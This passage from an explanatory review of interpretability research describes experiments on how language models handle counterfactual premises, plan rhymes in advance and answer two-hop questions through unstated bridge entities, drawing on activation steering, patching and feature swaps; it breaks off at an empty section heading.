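The answers can differ when something is hidden. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses the example of steering through unseen currents. Suppose a model predicts that a craft will end up 10 metres east of its start on one heading and 25 metres east on another, averaged over all the currents it might meet. The craft takes the first heading and ends up 14 metres east, so the current must have pushed it 4 metres further than average. On the second heading, it would have ended up at about

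14 + (25 − 10) = 29 metres

The model alone would predict 25, because it does not use what the real trip showed about the current. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that a model trained only on what happened cannot answer this kind of question by itself. Adding the observed result, as above, gives a good estimate if the current affects both headings roughly equally. Go and chess involve no hidden information or chance, so both questions have the same answer in those games.

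Language models have done much worse at predicting a program's output when they must first infer a hidden value. For example, if a program adds a secret number to its input and turned 3 into 10, a model must infer that the number was 7 before it can say what the program would have done with 5. If the model is told the number, it only has to run the program on a new input. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) compares tasks with and without this inference. Two models trained to reason at length, OpenAI's o4-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, were almost perfect at the coding tasks that did not require it but got fewer than half of the others right.

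These scores don't show what happens inside a model that answers correctly, but an experiment on a much simpler network comes closer to doing so. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) studies a network with a hidden state of 192 numbers that predicts how two objects move and collide. By changing that state along only four directions, the experimenters could switch the network to the trajectory of a situation that had not occurred, and the network then continued that trajectory by its own computation. This resembles the Sokoban experiments, in which the network filled in the rest of a route after researchers had written its first step. However, the training data for the main networks included altered trajectories of this kind, and the four directions were specific to one trained network.

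### Premises that contradict what a model has learned

A language model that answers "France" when asked where Paris is may only be using a cached response. If the user first asks it to suppose that Paris is in Italy, the cached response is wrong. The test resembles moving the wall in the maze while the agents watch.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), the best-known early study of this kind, altered whole tasks. Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and three other models eleven familiar tasks and versions with one rule changed. For example, they asked for sums in base 9, where 46 + 27 is 74, and asked whether chess openings were legal if knights and bishops swapped starting places. They also asked simple control questions, such as which number follows another in base 9, to check that the models had understood the change. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but clearly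 worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual rules.

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, gave eleven models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, logic problems with believable and unbelievable content, and told them to use only the premises. For example, the conclusion "all cats are Siamese" is false, but it follows from the premises "either all cats are Siamese or all felines are cats" and "not all felines are cats". The models averaged 72 per cent on the believable problems and 58 per cent on the unbelievable ones.

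Longer chains of reasoning did not widen the gap much. There was hardly any gap on the simplest inferences, such as "if A then B; A; so B", but it exceeded 30 percentage points on some forms that involve negation, including the one in the cat example. When Joishy and colleagues first asked the models whether the conclusion was true in reality, the average gap fell from 14 points to 7. That suggests the models could often do the logic but stored knowledge interfered with it, much as people tend to accept a bad argument if they like its conclusion.

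In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) varied how the premise related to what a model had learned. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) yes-or-no questions about causes, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table gives approximate results for the models without extra training.

| Premise | Example | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
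| Repeats stored knowledge | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90 to 100 |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60 to 75 |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | About 50 |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly 100 for GPT-5 |

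Further training on 160 examples raised GPT-4o's score on new premises to about 90 per cent but barely helped with contradictory ones. Yamin and colleagues see two opposite errors in their experiments, ignoring the premise and following it blindly.

In the cactus example, someone who accepts that heavy rain makes deserts expand could still believe that it drowns cacti, and answer "no". The premise changes one belief but leaves unclear which others should change with it. Some of the errors may therefore be reasonable answers to unclear questions, and if the intended answer were often debatable, one would expect a score near chance.

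Yamin and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by training small transformers from scratch on invented facts. The task was like asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The network has to chain two facts, keeping the stored fact that the tower is in Paris but replacing the fact that Paris is in France. In other questions, the premise changed the first fact in the chain or was irrelevant to the answer. (A later section covers questions that chain two facts.)

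When the networks learned the invented facts first and were trained on suppositions afterwards, they soon learned to repeat whatever the premise named. This gives the right answer, "Italy", when the premise is that the Eiffel Tower is in Italy, but it also puts the tower in Canada when the premise is that New York is in Canada. The networks never became good at ignoring irrelevant premises. But when suppositions were part of the training from the start, accuracy came close to 100 per cent even on the hardest type of question. A transformer can therefore learn to override one fact and keep the others without any component built for the purpose, but whether it does so depends heavily on its training.

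*The Illusion of What If* (2026), by Wang, Du and colleagues, tests newer models on 220 open-ended counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, with 64.6 out of 100, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The scores are GPT-5.4's ratings of how well the answers stated each causal step and covered the points on a prepared list, not percentages of correct answers. Both GPT models come from OpenAI, so the judge may favour answers in a familiar style. The test also has no matching questions about real events, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the difficulty comes from the false premise, or whether the gap that Wu and colleagues found has closed.

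### A built-in model and a supposition in words

MuZero's design settles some questions that took careful experiments to answer for Leela. A hidden state for a move that nobody has played stands in for the resulting position, and the search uses it to choose a real move. The state can misrepresent that position, since MuZero may play badly if the model overrates it. But the component is called a model because of its job, which doesn't tell us how well it depicts the game. A state many moves ahead in the search may represent little more than that Black is winning, with no definite arrangement of stones.

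Language models pose the reverse difficulty, since they answer some counterfactual questions correctly, but it isn't clear that an internal stand-in for the supposed situation produces those answers. When a prompt falsely supposes that Paris is in Italy, the network can respond directly to the words "Paris" and "Italy". A model that reasons in writing can also record intermediate conclusions in its text and read them back, as Facchin's Sudoku players do.

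A better test would use a question whose answer appears nowhere in the prompt, such as "If Paris were in Italy, what language would the street signs near the Eiffel Tower be in?" To answer "Italian" without writing out any steps, a model has to combine the supposition with two stored facts, that the tower is in Paris and that people in Italy speak Italian. Experimenters could look for activations that encode the supposed country and replace them with those for Spain, without changing the prompt. If the answer changed to "Spanish" while answers about the Colosseum stayed the same, the model would be using an internal state that represents a counterfactual location for Paris.

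## Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

When a language model writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can look inside it for something specific that is not yet in the text, the word that will end the second line. In the best-known example, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and also make sense in the second line, and a careless start to that line can make this impossible. For instance, hardly any word would do both after "He peeled it and put it in the".

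When the model starts its line, the text contains "grab it" but not "rabbit", and attention heads can attend to "grab it" at every step. The model could therefore improvise the line and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end. It could use "grab it" throughout the line to favour words that tend to lead to a rhyme. Or it could choose "rabbit" at the start and compose a line that ends with it. All three methods could produce the same couplet, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it used.

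Most of them start with the line break. The model computes its activations there in the same pass that produces the first word of the new line, so any choice it makes there comes before the line exists. Attention heads at later positions can read those activations.

### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined Haiku's couplet with a cross-layer transcoder. This second network represents the model's activations as a combination of features, each responding mostly to one thing, such as a particular word or sound. At the line break, six tokens before the end of the second line, they found active features for "rabbit" and "habit". Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated both. The word "carrot" might activate a feature for rabbits even without the rhyme, but it has no such connection with "habit".

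When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit". The new line also dropped the comparison introduced by "like", so the features had influenced the middle of the line as well as its end. The researchers then suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at each position in the text, and it changed the final word only when they did it at the line break.

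The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. One poem began with a bot named Claude, which Haiku would normally have rhymed with "flawed". With "green" injected, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green". That line doesn't rhyme, but it leads grammatically to "green", so a cached link from one rhyme word to another can't explain it.

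The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some, or Haiku may not always plan. As Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?*, they also did not report how strongly they altered the features. Outsiders can't repeat the whole experiment because the model and the transcoder are proprietary, so later studies have mostly used models with publicly available weights.

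### Forward and backward planning

A model could represent the word that will end its line without this affecting the words it writes before it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore say that a model plans only if it meets two conditions. The first is forward planning, in which an inner state that represents a later word causes the model to write that word. The second is backward planning, in which the same state also causes the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit. A model that has just read "The capital of Texas" may already have a state for "Austin" that later causes it to write that word. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this would be forward planning only.

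In their simplest test, a model must choose the article that fits the next noun. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the next word will be "accountant". Since "a" is much more common in English, a model that ignores the coming noun will usually write "a". Hanna and Ameisen tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". The largest, with 14 billion, wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it.

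In the largest model, features for accountants and accounting were active at the word "is". They activated other features that promote "an", so the noun the model had not yet written influenced the article before it. Setting the noun features to zero made models worse at the "an" sentences they had got right. Multiplying these features by five made models much better at the "an" sentences they had got wrong, whereas multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither zeroing nor multiplying the noun features had much effect on sentences that called for "a", where the model's default was already correct.

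Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the feature for "accountant" directly pushes the output towards "an", since the two words so often occur together. When they changed the noun features again while holding all the others fixed, the effects were much weaker, so much of the influence must pass through the features for "an". A model could also be treating "an accountant" as a single long word, though this is less plausible for their second task, which has sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1". The verb in these sentences depends on a number that the model has yet to write. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could often work out the number but didn't use it in time to choose the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

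Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, obtained similar results by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations. To make the pattern, they averaged a model's activations over questions with one answer, such as "elephant", and subtracted the average for questions with another, such as "whale". In all 23 models they tested, adding the pattern at the end of a question changed how often the model gave each answer and how often it wrote "a" or "an" before the answer.

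Maar and colleagues also gave one of these models, Google's Gemma-3-27B, a puzzle about seven keys, four of them lost. Steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" 93 per cent of the time and then "1" 58 per cent of the time. When they typed "is" into the text, the model never wrote "1", so the change of verb alone does not explain the change of number. On most of the other puzzles, however, steering seldom changed the number.

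The state for "accountant" is a good candidate for a stand-in because it represents a word that isn't in the text yet and guides the choice of the word before it. If the model were using a cached link from "financial records is" to "an", removing the noun features should not have affected its choice of "an". But this is planning only one word ahead, and planning a line of verse around its rhyme means looking further ahead.

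### Looking back near the end of the line

When the same Qwen-3 models wrote couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found a different mechanism. One first line was "Fury burns where calm once stayed", and the 14-billion-parameter model answered with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It did so roughly as follows:

1. The model wrote the first half of its line with little sign of a plan.
2. About halfway through, features that mark the approach of the end of a line of verse became active.
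3. These features directed attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the sound "-ayed" were active.
4. The sound features became active in the second line too, and stayed active until the model wrote "laid".

Hanna and Ameisen then weakened the sound features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model ended about 40 per cent of its lines with the new rhyme. Without this change, it rhymed 60 per cent of its lines correctly. They count this result as forward planning.

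To test for backward planning, the researchers took lines written with and without this steering and removed the last word of each. They then had the model supply the missing word while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the wording of the steered lines had led up to that rhyme, the model should have reached it more often from those lines, but it did so about equally often from both kinds.

Models sometimes prepared for a word over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen switched on features of this kind while models were continuing simple stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that led to the word, such as "had a recurring dream".

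### Where the model reads the rhyme

Ma and Rui looked for the position in the text from which a model takes its rhyme. In their terms, a position has a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can read the coming rhyme word there much better than elsewhere. It is a "causally active planning site" if replacing its activations with those from a poem with a different rhyme makes the model use that rhyme in the new line. They tested 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters.

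In ordinary prose, their probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did. In couplets, a probe at the line break did far better at predicting the rhyme word, which came eight tokens later on average. Its advantage over a probe one position later tended to grow with model size and was clear in the largest model of each family. Judged by probes alone, all three families seem to start planning as they get bigger.

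Patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui used pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, either at the last word of the line or at the line break. When the patch worked, the model wrote a line such as "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows the percentage of lines that used the new rhyme when they replaced the activations at every layer.

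| Model | Patch at last word (%) | Patch at line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Gemma-3-27B was the only model whose rhyme came from the line break. Ma and Rui patched it one layer at a time and found that the source of the rhyme moved partway through the network. In the early layers, patching the last word was highly effective at changing the rhyme and patching the line break was not. This reversed around layer 30, and at layer 33 patching the line break redirected 63 per cent of lines. That figure is rough, since it comes from five pairs of lines whose individual rates ranged from 40 to 90 per cent, but a steering experiment with much more data showed the same change at the same depth. Five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information to the line break. When Ma and Rui sent the new word's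 information through those five heads alone, 57 per cent of lines took the new rhyme.

The other large models contain information about the rhyme at the line break, but they rely on the rhyme word in the first line. They resemble the image network that did not use a count a probe could read. A model that can use a word already in the text needs no internal stand-in for it, which fits Facchin's point that the surroundings often supply what a task requires.

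### Why the verdicts differ

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "universal" in the models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Ma and Rui found a causally active planning site in only one of 14 models. The two papers' measurements conflict much less than their conclusions. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme in every model by changing the activations at the last word of the first line. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and the older Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

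The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether an effect at the last word counts as planning. Suppose the first line ends in "brick" and an experimenter changes the activations there to represent the sound of "pain". This is much like changing the word in the text. If the second line then rhymes with "pain", this shows that the model takes its rhyme from the first line, as any rhyming model must, but not that it has already chosen a word for the second.

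Maar and colleagues found better evidence by testing the words that lead up to the rhyme. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma-2-9B wrote a line about enduring "every trick". When steered towards the rhyme "-ain", it wrote "sun and rain" instead. The researchers took lines like these, deleted the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, and asked the models to fill in the missing word. All the models restored a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even though they could no longer see that the line belonged to a poem. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs, so the middle of the line had evidently adapted to the rhyme.

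In Qwen-3 models, some of which Maar and colleagues also tested, Hanna and Ameisen found little adaptation, probably because they kept steering the model while it filled in the last word. The rhyme was still available from the first line, so the model needed less information from the second. Deleting the first line makes the test more sensitive, but it doesn't show how early the preparation began, because "rain" is easy to guess once a line contains "sun and".

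In Gemma-2-9B, the preparation does seem to come late. Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in four couplets. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout, but usually influenced the choice of words only towards the end of the second. Such a model shapes its second line to suit the rhyme by attending to the end of the first, perhaps without ever representing the particular word it will use.

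Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. A feature counts as planning only if it promotes a specific later word and if suppressing it removes that word from the output, changes the next word and changes something in between. If the later word is already in the prompt, they leave the case undecided, because the model may only be attending to the word there. They gave Gemma-2-2B the line about the carrot, and it continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No features met the standard, and those that promoted "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word. They concluded that the model had probably improvised.

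The same model sometimes planned when writing computer programs. In one task, it had to write code to sort a list of pairs by their second item. As it was about to write a comma, a feature was already promoting the "1" that would later specify which item to sort by. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The missing "1" adds little evidence that the feature represented it, because closing the bracket left no place to write it.

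Jacopin's experiments suggest that the smallest models lack the mechanism found in Haiku. They covered four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-2B. When Jacopin injected a feature for "around" at the line break, Gemma-2-2B began 703 of 720 lines with that word but did not change its rhyme to match. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which keeps the poem's original rhyme. Haiku usually put an injected word at the end of the line instead.

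Because the chosen features might have been the wrong ones, Jacopin also patched the whole line break in Gemma-2-2B, using poems that differed only in the last word of the previous line. The patch produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Jacopin says only that the plan was "not recovered", and leaves open how large a model must be to show the whole Haiku result.

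### A sound or a particular word

Even in Gemma-3-27B, the activations at the line break may not represent a planned rhyme. When Ma and Rui patched in activations from a poem whose first line ended in "fear", the model wrote "appear" or another word that rhymed. The five heads may simply have copied the sound of "fear" to the line break. That sound belongs to a word already in the text, so a copy of it need not represent the word to come. Gemma-3-27B can also rhyme without the copy. When Maar and colleagues blocked its attention to either the first line's last word or the line break, it still rhymed well, and it failed only when they blocked both.

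A better test uses two words that rhyme, so that a change of sound can't produce the effect. After a first line ending in "tight", Maar and colleagues steered the models at the line break towards either "night" or "light". This changed the probability of either word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma-2-9B and 50 per cent in Gemma-3-27B. The larger model therefore seems to have some information about a particular word at the line break, although the experiment used only a handful of example lines to build the steering pattern. Steering towards a rhyme sound was more effective in both models.

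The Haiku experiment goes further, because the features at the line break were for particular words that had not appeared in the text. The "green" feature also responds to the word "green" in ordinary text, so it is not specific to planning either. Hanna and Ameisen observed the same for the "accountant" features. This is close to what Haugeland meant by a general scheme, since a state that represents a word on the page can also stand in for that word before it appears.

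*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers trained one language model to describe an activation in English and another to turn the description back into an activation. At the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. Such descriptions often contain invented details, so the researchers tested this one by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference between the two to the model's activation at the line break.

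The edit succeeded about half the time, with lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other lines were garbled. Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the model was not choosing its last word to rhyme with the text already written. But the edit also brought mice and cheese into the subject of the poem, so it tests for a planned word less precisely than injecting "green" does.

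A more direct intervention replaced the activation at the line break with the one built from the edited description. It had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on Haiku, at the layer where the earlier experiment had located the plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that in Opus the plan may matter most at a different layer or be spread over several tokens.

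## Answering a question through an unstated middle step

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". For a person this takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, but the word "Texas" is in neither the prompt nor the answer. If Haiku uses Texas as a middle step, it does so only in its activations, whereas a planned rhyme appears in the text at the end of the line.

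Researchers call this a two-hop question. They treat a relation as a function that takes one thing and returns another. If e₀ is the subject of the question and r₁ and r₂ are the two relations, then

e₁ = r₁(e₀) and e₂ = r₂(e₁), so e₂ = r₂(r₁(e₀))

Here e₀ is Dallas, r₁ is "the state containing", e₁ is Texas, r₂ is "the capital of" and e₂ is Austin. Texas is the bridge entity, the unstated item that links the two facts. Longer chains have more relations and more bridge entities.

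A network could also have learned a single link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Layer-Order Inversion* that the fact that we can write the question as two functions doesn't show that a model takes it apart that way. If Texas moved its capital to Houston, a model that works through Texas would need to learn only one new fact to answer correctly for every city in the state, whereas a model with direct links would have to change the link for each city. Language models often do badly when a change to one fact should change their other answers. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, cite findings that a model that knows whom a person married can learn that this person is the new president and still fail to name the president's spouse.

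### Right answers that skip the middle

"Dallas" and "Austin" appear together in many texts, so the answer "Austin" is poor evidence of a middle step. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) report in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* that Yang and colleagues tried to eliminate shortcuts based on such pairings in 2024 and found only limited evidence that large models chain facts internally.

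In a later study, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model might give that answer because Johansson's name often appeared near "United States" in its training data, or because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries. Yang and colleagues therefore dropped every question whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models still got about 80 per cent right when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5 per cent when it was a year, so they don't use a general method that works equally well for any kind of bridge entity.

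The Dallas question would not have passed this filter. To find out whether Haiku goes through Texas, researchers had to look inside it.

### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the same transcoder as for the carrot couplet. They grouped features with related meanings and traced how the groups influenced one another. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals in general. The "Texas" and capital features together promoted "Austin". A direct link from Dallas to Austin was active at the same time as this two-step route.

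This tracing describes the transcoder's approximation of Haiku, so the researchers also changed the features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for capitals in general hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for capitals in general, Haiku completed the sentence with a non-capital.

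They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

This is the best evidence of a stand-in from any experiment on two-hop questions. The prompt still contained "Dallas", and Haiku is unlikely to have learned a link from Dallas to Sacramento. The later layers evidently took whichever state the activations specified and looked up its capital. In the notation above, the researchers changed e₁ and left r₂ alone, and the output changed to r₂(California). The altered activations also meet Harding's misrepresentation condition, since they represented Dallas as being in the wrong state and led to the answer that would be right if it were there. Lindsey and colleagues made similar swaps with places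 that are not American states. Some of these required a stronger intervention, which suggests that the second step works more readily with some kinds of input than others.

The researchers selected this example from the prompts for which the method gave them a satisfying account, only about a quarter of those they tried. The swap may also be flawed, because if the "California" features carry some information about Sacramento, activating them partly inserts the answer.

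### Replacing a spider with an ant

A larger study from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, deals with both problems. It uses a tool called the Jacobian lens, which finds, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the pattern of activation that makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed

J_ℓ = the average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

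Here h(ℓ, t) stands for the activations at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) for the last layer's activations at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h(ℓ, t) alters h(final, t′). Because the average covers a thousand texts, a pattern has to promote its word in general, not just in one sentence.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pattern for "spider" was active, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" patterns the activations contained, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activations unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

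They repeated this with 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each substitute at random from the same category as the true bridge entity. The model's top answer changed to match the substitute in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The same kind of swap changed the planned last word of a couplet from "fight" to "light", and also changed the word before it.

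The researchers also swapped the answers, exchanging "8" for "6", to check whether the "spider" pattern contained some of the pattern for "8". If the animal patterns worked only by carrying the answers, both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth. The bridge swaps took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier in the network, so the model was using the bridge entity before it had computed the answer.

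Another experiment used prompts that name a country and ask for its capital, language or continent. When the researchers made the same replacement of "France" with "China" in the activations for each question, the model gave the answer for China every time. The prompt names France, so the model did not have to work out the country itself. But the result shows that several different second steps can use the same internal state, as one would expect if that state represented a country rather than an answer. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap between countries and years.

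The word "workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which the brain's specialised processes share a small store of information that many of them can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a plan for where to shop, which people can describe and reason with, unlike the processes that adjust their posture. The researchers don't claim that language models have the whole architecture the theory attributes to the brain, and they take no position on whether models experience anything.

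Their comparison rests partly on tests in which the same information matters for one task and not for another. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. A probe could have detected the "Spanish" pattern in both cases, since it was active in both, but only the question about the author depended on it. The model can continue a Spanish text by responding to the text itself.

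The researchers also removed the ten strongest patterns at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while scores for judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions hardly changed. But translation and summarising also got worse, so these patterns do more than link facts.

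The swaps failed in 30 to 46 per cent of the two-hop trials. The model may have relied on a shortcut in those cases, or the lens may have missed part of the bridge entity, since it has patterns only for single-token concepts.

### A direct link that nobody taught

Removing questions whose subject and answer appeared together in training does not rule out a direct link between them. Lin and colleagues show that even a network too simple to take two steps can form such a link when the two never appear together in its training data. Their simple network gives each input word a score for every possible answer, adds up each answer's scores and chooses the answer with the highest total.

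Their training data contained the two single facts but never the combined question. It also contained what they call an identity bridge, an extra example that maps each bridge entity to itself, such as "Texas" to "Texas". The invented scores in this table show how such a network can then answer the Dallas question:

| Input | Texas | California | Austin | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
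| State containing | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital of | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

With only the first two rows, "Texas" wins, the right answer to the single question. With all three rows, "Austin" wins, but the score for Texas doesn't affect that result. If we swapped the scores for Texas and California in the Dallas row, the network would still answer "Austin", so it would fail the test that Haiku passed.

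"Dallas" gets a score of 2 for "Austin" even though no training example pairs them. The examples about Texas give the Texas row high scores for both "Texas" and "Austin". The examples about Dallas require only a high score for "Texas", but training tends to find weights that reuse the same patterns, so the Dallas row also gets some of the score for "Austin". Lin and colleagues prove that this happens in their simple network when there is one type of first relation. Without the identity examples, the Dallas row carries almost no information about the right capital, and the network fails.

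An ordinary small transformer trained on the same data had a similar pattern of scores. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of first relations from one to nine, its accuracy on combined questions fell much as the simple network's did. In larger language models that they trained further, correct two-hop answers consistently coincided with a link from subject to answer. Those models could also have used a route through the bridge entity, since Haiku had both, but the link makes a correct answer to a new combination weaker evidence of two steps than it seems.

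### Answers that appear before the middle items

If a model works through a chain one fact at a time, each bridge entity should become readable in an earlier layer than the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on two older models, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using questions with two to four hops that the models answered correctly. To find out what information an activation carried, they copied it into a different prompt and read the model's continuation. The table gives the average layer at which each item first became readable in Llama 3.

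| Length of chain | First bridge entity, at the subject | Answer, at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three hops | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 |

With two hops the order is as expected, but with four hops the answer comes first. Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers retrieve many related items at once and that later layers select among them. When they corrupted early activations at the last word, the probability of the correct answer fell, so the early retrieval seems to provide a rough first guess that influences the answer. Its effect was stronger in the weaker model and on longer chains.

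Liu and colleagues found no reversal in two-hop questions, so these results don't count against the finding that the model reaches its answer through Texas. But they give reason to doubt that a model handles four facts by taking more steps of the same kind. When an answer is readable early, it may still be one of many candidates, and later layers may use the bridge entities to confirm it.

### Knowing both facts is not enough

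A model can know that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas and still fail to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. One explanation, from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024), is that layers run in a fixed order, so a model can't go back to the layers that store facts about state capitals if it identifies Texas after they have run. When Biran and colleagues copied activations from later layers into earlier ones, giving models a second pass through those layers, the models answered more questions correctly.

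Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. The training data included every individual fact but only some of the two-hop combinations. The network learned to answer new combinations if their second fact had been the second step of some combination in training. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, the network never learned to use it in a chain, however long training lasted.

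By the fifth layer, the network had an activation that represented the bridge entity, but its upper layers could not always use it. Zhang and colleagues could replace this activation with one for the same entity from a different fact without spoiling the answer, while random noise in the same place did spoil it. When the network learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn it into an output. The upper layers therefore never learn to apply that fact to a bridge entity that the lower layers have just produced. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper and lower halves share the same weights and ran the input through them twice, the network could handle all the types of combination.

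This network had a stand-in that guided its answers, but it could apply only some of its knowledge to that stand-in. Karmim, Martí and colleagues found an even narrower ability in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026). They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and trained small language models on them. For some of these people, the training text also included statements that combined facts, such as when a person's friend was born. With the best mixture of such statements, a model answered 76 per cent of new two-hop questions about these people. The same models scored only 1 or 2 per cent for people who had appeared only in single facts, although a model could answer 97 per cent of the single-fact questions about them. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations for particular people rather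 than a reusable way of combining facts.

Oddly, statements that named the friend did not help by themselves, perhaps because they let the model take the name from the text. Statements that didn't name the friend worked much better because they required the same inference as the test.

Larger models are less limited. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned in further training, but could combine one such fact with ordinary knowledge. This success is good evidence that the models combine facts, because they cannot have memorised answers about a subject that didn't exist during their original training. The findings from the small networks suggest why one ordinary fact might help. A real fact has probably appeared in many statements that combine it with other facts, so the model has already learned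 to use it as part of a chain.

### Recent scores without written steps

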